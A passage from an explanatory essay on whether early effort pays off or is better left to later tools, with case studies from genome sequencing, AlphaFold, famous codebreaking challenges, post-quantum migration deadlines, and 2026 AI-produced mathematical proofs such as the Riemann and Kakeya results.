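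Schloss reports that the programme helped to fund versions of virtually all the sequencing technologies now on sale. Private investors also paid for them, so the machines might have existed without the programme. But some of the ideas needed more patience than most investors have. In 1995 David Deamer and Daniel Branton received a grant to read DNA by passing it through a tiny hole, or nanopore, in a membrane. In 1996 they published evidence that the method could work, but the first commercial nanopore sequencer didn't appear until 2015. The company that sold it had no direct NHGRI funding, but it licensed technology from several researchers who had received it.

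Schloss's history gives some support both for and against the idea that the government could have funded the machines and skipped the expensive sequencing. The large centres improved existing methods because they used them every day and knew which steps were slow. They also told manufacturers what was wrong with new machines. But they had little time for radical ideas, and the geneticist Richard Myers recalled that any change to a working production line disrupted it. The radical methods mostly came from separate grants, many of them to physicists and engineers, so a programme devoted only to technology might also have produced the parallel machines. The better argument for the early start is that such a programme could not have produced the reference genome that made the machines' short fragments so useful.

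The case for having started early is weaker now, because newer machines read fragments thousands of letters long, which laboratories can assemble without a reference genome. PacBio (2026) lists a genome sequenced this way at $345. People who had waited could make a good reference cheaply today, but they would have waited at least 12 years longer than the Human Genome Project did, because PacBio did not sell its first sequencer until 2011.

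### The part that had to wait until 2022

The finished sequence of 2003 covered about 98% of the parts of the genome that contain genes, but it left gaps where the same sequence repeats many times, such as in the centromeres, the pinched regions of chromosomes that help cells divide. The committee had asked in 1988 whether repeats would make it hard to put the pieces in order. They did in these regions, and Sanger's method could not solve the problem at any reasonable price.

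The project's leaders declared success and left the gaps for later. In 2022 the international Telomere-to-Telomere consortium published the first complete sequence of a human genome except for the Y chromosome. It published the Y chromosome in 2023. The consortium combined very accurate fragments of around 20,000 letters with nanopore fragments of 100,000 letters or more, which were long enough to span most of the repeats. About 8% of the genome had been missing or wrong until then, and the new sequence added or corrected nearly 200 million letters.

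It was sensible to leave the gaps, the last 8% of the genome, until better tools existed. The gaps contained few known genes, so most medical research could proceed without them, and the early tools were unsuited to sequencing them. Holding back the other 92% until the gaps could be filled would have delayed the useful part by almost 20 years.

### Protein structures and AlphaFold

Early work had an even more direct effect on a later tool in the study of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. The gene determines the order of the amino acids, so sequencing the gene reveals that order cheaply. Finding the shape used to require an experiment.

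Researchers most often determine a protein's structure by crystallizing it, scattering X-rays off the crystals and calculating the atoms' positions from the resulting pattern. One structure can take months or years, and some proteins never form usable crystals. The managers of the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive of structures, estimate that repeating a typical one would cost about $100,000. The archive opened in 1971 with seven structures, held about 140,000 by the spring of 2018 and passed 200,000 in 2023.

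In 2020 the AI company DeepMind showed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict many protein structures about as accurately as an experiment, in minutes or hours. By 2022 it had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Determining that many structures by experiment would have cost $20 trillion at $100,000 each.

AlphaFold learned from the structures in the archive, so biologists could not all have waited for it, though one who had spent three years on a structure in 2010 might conclude that waiting would have been better. DeepMind trained it on the structures available by April 2018, which would have cost about $14 billion to produce at the same price. The program also compares a protein with related ones from other species, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. It can do this only because cheap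 sequencing has filled databases with related proteins.

Since 1994, experimenters have also supplied newly solved protein structures to a contest called CASP, whose organisers ask teams to predict them before they are published. Because the teams can't look up the answers, the results showed how fast the predictions were improving and when they had become good enough to use.

AlphaFold may not have needed every one of those structures. When the OpenFold team retrained their open copy of AlphaFold on a sample of about 10,000 protein chains, less than a tenth of the usual data, it was nearly as accurate. A single laboratory could have stopped work without affecting the program, but if all of them had stopped in the 1970s, AlphaFold would have had nothing to learn from. The sample also came from the full variety of the archive, and nobody in 1990 could have known which 10,000 proteins a future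 program would need.

AlphaFold has not replaced the experiments. Many proteins change shape as they work, and the program usually predicts only one form. AlphaFold 2 also leaves out the drugs, metals and other small molecules that attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, predicts many of these combinations, but less reliably. When structural biologists compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with X-ray data, most matched closely, but some were wrong even where the program had reported high confidence. Drug designers still want to see where a drug binds. Laboratories add well over 10,000 structures to the archive each year, and they often solve them faster by starting from AlphaFold's prediction.

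## When have codebreakers gained by waiting?

A codebreaking challenge has a publication date, and anyone can check a solution, so we can compare people who started early with people who started late.

### RSA-129 and the 40 quadrillion years

*A new kind of cipher* (Gardner, 1977) introduced readers of Scientific American to RSA, an encryption method named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. Each user publishes a large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone can encrypt a message with this number, but the only known way to decrypt it is to use the primes. Multiplying two primes is easy, while recovering them from the product, called factoring, is very hard.

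The column included an encrypted message and a $100 prize for decrypting it. The number to factor, later known as RSA-129, had 129 digits. Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years on a computer that could do a billion multiplications of such numbers a second. Cook (2025), in *Looking back at Martin Gardner's RSA article*, points out the tension between that estimate and the offer of a prize. But the estimate covered only the methods known in 1977.

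A team factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994, after 17 years, and named its paper, *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, after the secret message. In it, Atkins, Graff and colleagues suspect that Rivest based his estimate on Pollard's rho method, which was probably the fastest with a published analysis at the time and needs about 2√*p* steps to find a prime factor *p*. They also suspect that he miscounted the zeros, because their own calculation gives 4 quadrillion years. Rivest could not remember how he had done the calculation.

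The team used a newer method, the quadratic sieve. It looks for two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by *r*, the number being factored. Then *r* divides *x*² − *y*², which equals (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and about half the time *x* − *y* shares exactly one prime with *r*.

For example, suppose *r* = 1649. The square of 41 is 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 1649, and the square of 43 is 1849, which leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 32 × 200 = 6400, which is 80². So the squares of 41 × 43 and 80 leave the same remainder. Dividing 41 × 43 by 1649 leaves 114, and 114 − 80 = 34. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, which gives 1649 = 17 × 97.

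The sieve can therefore collect a great many moderately lucky numbers, whose remainders break up into small primes, and look for a combination that makes a square, instead of needing one very lucky number. This advantage grows with the size of the number being factored. Going from 120 digits to 129 makes the sieve's work about five times as large, but would make the rho method's work nearly 180 times as large.

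Computers can also share the collecting, because each one can test different numbers. About 600 volunteers with more than 1,600 machines did 80% of it, and several MasPar parallel computers did the rest. Together they gathered 8.4 million results in less than 220 days. One of the MasPar machines then spent 45 hours searching for combinations, and the fourth one the team tried gave the two primes.

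Atkins and colleagues' figures make it possible to separate the causes of the improvement.

| Method | Computer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Best method of 1977 (125 digits) | Rivest's imaginary machine | 40 quadrillion years |
| Elliptic curve method, from the 1980s | Rivest's imaginary machine | 2 months |
| Quadratic sieve | Rivest's imaginary machine | Less than a day |
| Quadratic sieve | One Sparc 10 workstation | 120 years |
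| Quadratic sieve | Volunteers' machines and MasPars | Less than 220 days |

Better algorithms explain the whole gap between the forecast of quadrillions of years and the result, because the project had far less computing power than Rivest had assumed. He had assumed a machine that still "stretches the imagination" in 1994, equivalent to about 3 million mips (millions of instructions per second). The whole project averaged roughly 8,000 mips.

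Faster hardware and volunteers still cut the job from centuries to months. A VAX, a popular 1977 computer rated at about 1 mips, would have needed roughly 5,000 years to run the quadratic sieve. A 1994 workstation was about 40 times faster, and sharing the job sped it up another 200 times. These factors are rough because the sieve spends most of its time waiting for memory, which mips ratings don't measure. For example, an old Sun 3/50, rated at 1.5 mips, would have finished in 1,100 years.

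Without a better algorithm, a single computer that started at 1 mips in 1977 and doubled in speed every 18 months, with free upgrades, would have needed until about 2090 to do the work Rivest estimated. Anyone who began in 1977 with that year's methods was wasting electricity. But the people who made the later success possible had spent those years working on the mathematics of factoring, not waiting.

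As with sequencing, forecasts were fairly accurate while the method stayed the same. Researchers had predicted from a 116-digit factorisation that 120 digits would take 950 mips years, and it took 825. The same kind of extrapolation gave 4,200 for RSA-129, which took between 4,000 and 6,000. Atkins and colleagues expected the quadratic sieve to need at least 500,000 mips years for a 512-bit (155-digit) number. They warned that a newer algorithm, the number field sieve, might do better, and advised against any firm prediction. In 1999 another team used the number field sieve to factor a number of that size in about 8,000 mips years.

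### LCS35, a puzzle that more computers could not speed up

Rivest designed his next long puzzle so that volunteers could not split the work. He made it for a time capsule marking the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science in April 1999, and he wanted it to take about another 35 years to solve. The solver starts with the number 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number of more than 600 digits, and repeats this with each remainder about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Rivest knew the prime factors of the fixed number, which gave him a shortcut to the answer.

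He expected solvers to replace their computers every year. He assumed that chips would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034. Under those assumptions, a solver who began in 1999 would have done only 8% of the squarings by 2012.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, began computing the solution to the puzzle in 2015 on one core of an ordinary processor. He had the answer in April 2019, after three and a half years, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. His processor did about 760,000 squarings a second, while Rivest's assumptions imply about 50,000 for a computer of 2015. Sixteen years of computing on Rivest's schedule would have completed about 15% of the puzzle, and Fabrot's processor could do that much in six months.

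A second team, Cryptophage, led by the technology executive Simon Peffers, began in March 2019. It used a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a single task, and a squaring method designed for that chip. Its computation took about two months, roughly a twentieth of the time Fabrot's took. Fabrot still finished a few weeks earlier, and a reader of ScienceBlogs (2019) noted that he had won without the faster approach.

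Waiting saved Cryptophage a huge amount of computing time, but Fabrot finished slightly sooner. Cryptophage would have finished first if it had started six weeks earlier. Its two months of computing also leave out the time its engineers spent designing the method and the circuits, work that Fabrot didn't need to do.

Fabrot could not have gained much by waiting for a better ordinary processor. His job was about as long as the 41-month example in Gottbrath's paper, which finishes three months sooner if it starts a year later, assuming speeds double every 18 months. But by then the speed of a single core took more than 28 months to double, so his run was shorter than the critical run time and he was right to start at once. A different kind of machine nearly beat him, and Gottbrath's formula doesn't predict when such machines will arrive.

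Rivest has since set a replacement, which MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* expects to take at least 15 years.

### RC5-72 and the limits of brute force

In 1997 Rivest's company, RSA, offered prizes for finding the keys to messages encrypted with RC5, another of his ciphers. Unlike the factoring challenge, this one has no known shortcut that helps much, so the practical method is to try every key. Each extra bit in the key doubles the number of keys to try.

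The volunteer network distributed.net found a 56-bit key in 1997, after 250 days. It found a 64-bit key in July 2002, after 1,757 days, having tried 83% of the possibilities. In December 2002 it began on a 72-bit key, which has 256 times as many possibilities as a 64-bit key. RSA withdrew its prizes for finding the keys in 2007, but the volunteers carried on. By the mid-2020s they had tried a little over a tenth of the possible 72-bit keys without finding the right one.

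At the average speed of the 64-bit search, trying every 72-bit key would take nearly 1,500 years. If the network's speed had doubled every 18 months, the search would have finished in about 14 years, early in 2017. The network didn't keep up that pace. Its total speed depends on how many people take part as well as on how fast their machines are, and it is hard to keep people in an unpaid search with no end in sight.

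The early volunteers contributed almost nothing to the search itself, since a modern graphics card can quickly repeat what took an old desktop years. But there is little hope in waiting for a better algorithm either, because designers of good ciphers leave as little as they can of the kind of mathematical structure that a clever algorithm could exploit in RSA-129.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

In another long search, computing power did not matter. Much of the internet's security relies on elliptic curves, equations whose solutions can be combined in a way that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In 2000 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a set of standard curves. Software derives each curve from an arbitrary number, called its seed, using a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can control the result.

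The seeds came from the National Security Agency (NSA) without explanation. Some people feared that the agency had tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only the agency knew. Most specialists thought this unlikely, but the suspicion lasted more than 25 years.

The best clue came from Jerry Solinas of the NSA, who generated the seeds and remembered hashing a joke. In one version, quoted in Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the phrase was something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Solinas had tried every similar phrase he could think of, and none matched. He died in 2023. Later that year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a reward of $12,288, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, Valsorda presented the problem as a job for password crackers, who are experts at guessing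 phrases from their hashes. He warned that memory is fallible and that some of the details might be wrong.

The passphrase theory was wrong. In October 2026 an internal Claude model from Anthropic found the true origin of the NIST elliptic curve seeds in less than half an hour. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, reports that the employee who posed the problem did not mention the theory. Claude guessed that a 1990s program had used an ordinary random number generator, and looked for traces of one.

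Owen (2026) describes the steps in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*. Some of the seeds had a zero at the start of every 32-bit block, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. lrand48, a generator in the C standard library, produces this pattern because it outputs only 31 bits at a time. Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the clock read 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd that the program tried.

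The passphrase theory misled people in two ways. A hash doesn't show whether a guess is close, so after thousands of failures people could still think they just needed to try more phrases. The theory also implied that the seeds would have no pattern, because the output of a good hash has none, so people who believed it had no reason to look for a suspicious row of zeros. Owen notes that Anthropic employees had earlier searched for the phrase and found nothing.

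Comparing half an hour with 25 years is misleading, because few people worked on the question for most of that time, and those who did had a false lead that Claude didn't have. The mathematics was already old, and a cryptographer in 2000 could have tested the clock theory on a desktop computer. The better tool supplied an idea that a person could have had at any time.

The idea was easy to check. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own version of the program and reproducing the seeds. He calculated that an NSA employee free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998 would have had about 30 bits of choice, far fewer than the 70 that one proposed method of hiding a weakness would have used. It is still unclear why the program skipped about half of the seeds that seem to have been usable. According to Antipov (2026), in *Claude за полчаса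 раскрыл тайну чисел от АНБ*, nobody has yet recovered the origin of one seed for B-163, a less popular curve.

The answer did not change how secure the curves are. Valsorda thinks the speculation during the years without it damaged confidence in sound cryptography, but that harm was modest.

### When the defender has a deadline

Waiting suits an attacker who can keep a copy of the message. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates with the quantum states of particles or circuits, could factor large numbers efficiently and so break encryption that relies on factoring being hard. His method also breaks elliptic-curve encryption. No quantum computer has been large and reliable enough to use it on real keys, but storage is cheap, so an attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once such a computer exists, with far less work than it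 would take now.

The defender can't take the recording back. Encrypting the same file again with a stronger method protects new copies but not the one the attacker has.

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple rule for how long a defender can wait. Let *X* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years it will take to move to encryption that resists quantum computers, and *Z* the number of years until the attack works. If

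*X* + *Y* > *Z*,

it is already too late to protect everything. The last message sent under the old system goes out after *Y* years and must stay secret for another *X*, and the attack arrives before that time is up.

NIST published its first three standards for replacement methods in August 2024. Official dates for *Y* are mostly 2035. In a November 2024 draft, NIST proposed to discourage 2,048-bit RSA and elliptic curves of similar strength after 2030, and to forbid all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, including the stronger P-256, after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants the most important systems moved by 2031 and the rest by 2035. In March 2026 Google set its own target of 2029.

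*Z* is much harder to estimate. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that a quantum computer would need 20 million qubits, its basic units, to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney reduced the estimate to under a million qubits running for less than a week. In March 2026 Google researchers estimated that fewer than 500,000 qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. No machine that large existed, but the requirement for RSA had fallen twentyfold in six years, even though both RSA estimates assumed hardware of the same quality. As with RSA-129, a forecast based only on improvements in hardware will probably put the date too late.

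Take data that must stay secret for ten years, and count from 2026.

| Migration ends | Attack works | *X* + *Y* | *Z* | Messages the attacker can read in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 2035 | 19 | 9 | Those sent from 2025 to 2035 |
| 2035 | 2040 | 19 | 14 | Those sent from 2030 to 2035 |
| 2029 | 2035 | 13 | 9 | Those sent from 2025 to 2029 |
| 2029 | 2040 | 13 | 14 | None |

An organisation that follows the official timetable is safe only if the attack isn't possible until 2045, which seems a risky assumption. In a 2024 survey by Mosca and Marco Piani, experts on average put the chance of a suitable machine within ten years at between 19% and 34%, depending on how Mosca and Piani interpreted their answers. The survey was done before the newer estimates came out.

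For some data, even an immediate switch is too late. If a medical record must stay private for 50 years and the attack works in 2040, everything an attacker has recorded since 1990 is at risk. Migration can still help when it is "too late" by Mosca's rule. In the first three rows of the table, finishing a year sooner protects another year's messages.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are less urgent. An attacker can't use a future machine to forge a signature in the past, so *X* is usually zero and the defender only has to finish before the attack works. The exceptions are products such as cars and satellites when the key that checks their software is built into the hardware and has to last for decades.

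There is a reasonable case for not rushing. The new methods have been tested less than RSA, and some have failed. One of them, SIKE, had reached the fourth round of NIST's selection process when two researchers broke it in 2022, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. A company that had already replaced its old encryption with SIKE to guard against a future danger would have been open to attack immediately. Web browsers avoid this choice by combining an elliptic curve with one of the new methods, so that an attacker has to break both. This adds a little data to the start of each connection, but that is worth it to avoid having to guess *Z*.

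## What does the 2026 wave of AI proofs say about years spent on hard mathematics?

Bostrom advised leaving some of the eternal questions of mathematics to more competent successors, but nobody knew then when those successors would arrive. In 2026, AI systems began answering such questions every few weeks, so mathematicians can now compare their own years of work on a problem with the days a later tool needed.

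| Date in 2026 | Result | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | OpenAI |
| 19 July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939, on when a polynomial map can be reversed | Anthropic |
| 1 August | Ten results, including solutions to three problems posed by Paul Erdős | OpenAI |
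| 8 September | Proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an outside force, can break down | OpenAI |
| 6 October | 722 manuscripts on 372 problems | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Proofs about waves and about Yang–Mills theory, and the disproof of a central assumption of computer science | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic |

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the July result on a Sunday. According to Fortune (2026), others had verified it before Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, woke up the next morning. The counterexample is an explicit set of polynomials, which anyone with an algebra program can test.

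OpenAI's October release was much larger. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and posted manuscripts on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

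Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. Leech and colleagues estimate that the computing for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, all 4,000 attempts together cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each problem fully solved, which is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Some results were much more expensive. Schneider (2026), in *Headlines and inside stories*, writes that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes proof.

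### How many famous problems fell

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in the previous six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the best single year brought four. The recent pace, 64 a year, is 16 times the old record and more than 60 times the old average.

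djbinder found no sign that AI mostly finds counterexamples, which a patient search can sometimes turn up without much insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up 21% of OpenAI's October release.

The ranking measures attention, which is only a rough guide to importance. It favours problems that have a standard name or that other papers use as assumptions. One proof can also settle several entries when one conjecture implies another. The pace looks similar in a different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), for which language models compared pairs of problems to pick the more important one. Leech and colleagues found apparent proofs of 90 of the 500 in OpenAI's October release alone.

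A count of successes also doesn't show how likely AI is to solve a particular problem. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, list what announcements of AI proofs usually leave out: the failures, the cost, the amount of human guidance, and how much of the solution was already in the literature. To address most of these gaps, they chose 68 open Erdős problems in advance and gave five AI systems $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. The problems were hard and had remained unsolved after months of AI attempts, and OpenAI's unreleased model might have done better. Even so, AI is much less likely to solve a problem chosen in advance than the headlines suggest.

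Several of the most famous problems were still open in early December 2026:

- P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. In October OpenAI's model disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed for a standard logic puzzle grows exponentially with its size. The time could grow more slowly than that and still be hopelessly long, so P versus NP remains open.
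- The mass gap is the unsolved half of the Yang–Mills problem. It asks for a proof that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass greater than zero.
- The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture relates the fractional solutions of an elliptic curve to the behaviour of a certain function. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026) reports that OpenAI's manuscripts cover almost all members of certain families of curves, without Lean proofs.
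- The Collatz conjecture says that anyone who starts with a positive whole number, halves it when it is even, and triples it and adds one when it is odd will eventually reach 1. ProofAtlas lists a partial result, that a fixed share of starting numbers get there quickly.
- The Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force are a separate question, which OpenAI's September proof did not answer.

### What people contributed to the Riemann proof

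The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, says that the important zeros of the zeta function all lie on one particular line. These zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can stray from the expected number, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is at most roughly √*x*. For *x* = 10^16, that is an error of at most roughly 100 million in a count of about 280 trillion primes. OpenAI's October release included a weaker theorem, which limits the error to roughly *x*^(7/8), or 100 trillion in the same example.

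In August an internal Claude model had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, although Anthropic reports that the attempt produced a new result about the zeros. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes the company as saying that it did not expect the techniques from that attempt to lead to a proof. Alpöge and Claude had a proof about three months later.

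Alpöge had planned since his student days to attack the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool it might need. After he and Claude saw two quite different ideas work together in a simplified problem, he steered Claude towards a setting where the same combination might work for the real one, and Claude then got much further than he had.

The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for an analogue of the hypothesis for curves. To show that a curve has few points of a certain kind, Stepanov built a function that vanishes many times at each of them. If such a function has at most *D* zeros, counted with repetition, and vanishes *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N*·*m* ≤ *D*, so there are at most *D*/*m* points. A larger *m* gives a tighter limit.

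For a function to vanish many times over, its derivatives must vanish too, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof replaces this step with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed the length of the chain, about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*.

Stepanov's method and theta lifts both came from earlier human research, much of it on other questions. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a guide to the argument and includes a census of the published results the argument uses. Earlier work did contribute to the tool, but the useful work was not necessarily on the hypothesis itself. A year spent on a failed attempt that was never written up contributed nothing to this proof.

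The value of Alpöge's preparation is harder to judge. The August failure suggests that Claude needed him, but the model may also have improved by November. A fair test would have been to run the same model on the same problem without him.

### What Lean's library contributed

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far more than anyone could read. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all the files compiled without errors on the day of the announcement. A separately written checker accepted the complete proof in 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result the next day.

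The community could confirm the result quickly because people had already checked that the formal statement was the right one, which Lean can't do. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the zeta function, related functions and a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's main library. Experts had therefore vetted the statement before anyone had a proof. In November the community only had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it, and two independent programs did this.

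OpenAI's October release lacked that preparation, and four days later Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. The weaker theorem about the zeta function was easier to trust because its statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition.

AI is also taking over much of the work of writing Lean. In November, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported that AI's ability to "autoformalize" proofs, or translate them into a formal language, was changing mathematics. Libraries may therefore grow quickly with little human labour, which weakens the case for spending years formalizing old proofs by hand. The case for vetting definitions early is stronger, because someone who writes a definition before a proof exists can't tailor it to the proof, even by accident.

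### Did it pay to prove the Kakeya conjecture early?

In 1917 Sōichi Kakeya asked how little space a needle needs to turn all the way round. Abram Besicovitch showed that a set in the plane can contain a needle pointing in every direction and still have zero area. The Kakeya conjecture says that such a set in *n*-dimensional space must nevertheless have the full dimension *n*. A set has dimension *d* if the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover it grows like δ^(−*d*) as δ shrinks.

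Thomas Wolff proved in 1995 that *d* is at least 2.5 in three dimensions. For nearly thirty years, other mathematicians improved this bound only slightly. In February 2025, Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved that *d* is 3.

On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. The conjecture is, roughly, that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, and it implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The proof was formalized in Lean a day later, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI公布数学、计算机和物理学3项新发现*.

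Wang and Zahl published three long papers on the problem between October 2022 and February 2025. If they had worked on something else and the AI proof had arrived on the same date, the three-dimensional answer would therefore have come just under 20 months later. By Bostrom's measure, the value of at least 28 months of work by two exceptional mathematicians was having the theorem that much sooner. Nobody in 2022 could have known that the lead would be so short.

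Wang and Zahl's work was worth more than this if the AI proof depended on it, but the evidence on whether it did is mixed. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) explains that the three-dimensional proof does not extend directly to higher dimensions and that OpenAI's model relied on a new auxiliary differential equation, which suggests a separate route. But neither report traces the proof step by step, so the proof may still use some of Wang and Zahl's estimates. The model could also have learned from their papers during training without citing them.

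The AI proof clearly did owe something to other human work. Sogge supplied the conjecture. Other mathematicians had shown that it implies Kakeya, which connects a theorem about waves to a conclusion about needles. Wang herself, with Larry Guth and Ruixiang Zhang, had proved local smoothing for waves in two dimensions in 2019.

The early proof also gave people time to study it. Two months before the AI result, Terence Tao's *Rotating needles in space* (2026) explained the conjecture and the work that led to the three-dimensional proof for general readers.

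### Yang–Mills and credit for earlier work

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists have calculated with it for half a century, and experiments agree with the results, but nobody had proved that the four-dimensional quantum theory is mathematically well defined. An OpenAI model wrote such a proof on 9 September 2026, and the Lean version was ready on 16 October. When OpenAI announced the result ten days later, it withheld the manuscript on the advice of outside experts led by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Without the manuscript, other mathematicians could not see how much the proof relied on earlier human work.

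If an AI proof leaves out its sources, it looks as though the tool didn't need them, and anyone who uses such proofs to judge whether early work was worthwhile will undervalue it. Missing credit could also discourage future early work, since mathematicians get jobs and grants partly because others cite them.

The mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two other problems, which had almost nothing to do with each other. The trick replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from a distant part of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another. He found both papers in the solutions too. His reaction appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to OpenAI's October release. Like the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from,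 his papers were enabling work, although he had not written them for a machine.

If mathematicians stop getting credit for the work they share, they may stop sharing it. Auffinger (2026), in *Open problems, open mathematics*, reports that some colleagues no longer plan to post their papers online before publication, and that trainees are rushing papers out for fear that someone else will quickly carry out a strategy they have outlined. He admits that he now tells his own students to be careful about what they share. He argues that a field can deliberately change its incentives, citing as evidence the genome project's rules on rapid data release and a later agreement on credit for the people who produced the data.

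### Why a proof can usually wait

Mathematics is close to the ideal case for waiting. Checking proofs used to be a serious obstacle, and machine-checked proofs have removed it. In 1998, Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct, and Hales and a large team didn't finish a machine-checked version until 2014. Much other work can't be checked this way, which makes it harder to leave to AI.

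The advantage is smaller for results without a Lean proof, which made up more than half of OpenAI's October release. Henry Wilton, another mathematician whose reaction Proofs and Prompts published, expected people to need months to check and digest them.

Delay also rarely hurts anyone. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. Leech and colleagues say the same of the weaker theorem about the zeta function. The theorem removes chance from some tests of whether a number is prime, but the tests that rely on chance were already fast. Aaronson does expect practical uses eventually, once people understand the new ideas, so a delay of some years would do a little harm by postponing those uses.

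Mathematicians can also use a theorem before anyone has proved it, by assuming it. Many papers assume the Riemann hypothesis and work out what follows. Physicists did something similar with Yang–Mills theory. Delaying a proof therefore does less harm, because much of the later work doesn't have to wait for it.

But the assumption may be wrong. Hundreds of computer science papers had relied on the exponential time hypothesis to argue that certain problems have no fast solution. Their reasoning is still valid, but it no longer establishes that those problems are hard, because OpenAI's model disproved the hypothesis. In such cases the long wait did harm, because researchers who believed there was no much faster method had little reason to look for one.

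### What mathematicians think they should do now

Few mathematicians who wrote about the wave in 2026 recommended carrying on as before. Spending many years alone on a well-known, precisely stated conjecture now looks like a poor bet, since an AI system may settle it first for a few thousand dollars. But it is not hopeless, because OpenAI's model posted nothing on about 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University was working on the Navier–Stokes equations with Alpöge when OpenAI announced its proof. *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (Brumfiel, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

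Some mathematicians think solving problems so quickly does damage. Wilton calls open problems a resource that the community built up over decades or centuries, and says they provide structure, long-term goals and a measure of progress. Tao (2026) worries that AI is using up good problems and making them scarce. Anyone can invent new problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but most would teach nobody anything. He compares the shortage to a lack of drinking water in a country surrounded by sea.

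In Gottbrath's example, waiting made sense because buying a slow computer used up money that the group needed later. Tao worries instead that a fast tool will use up open problems. This counts against AI proofs only to the extent that struggling with a problem is worth more than its answer. That is at least arguable for Navier–Stokes or Yang–Mills, but it would be a strange claim to make about a cure for a disease.

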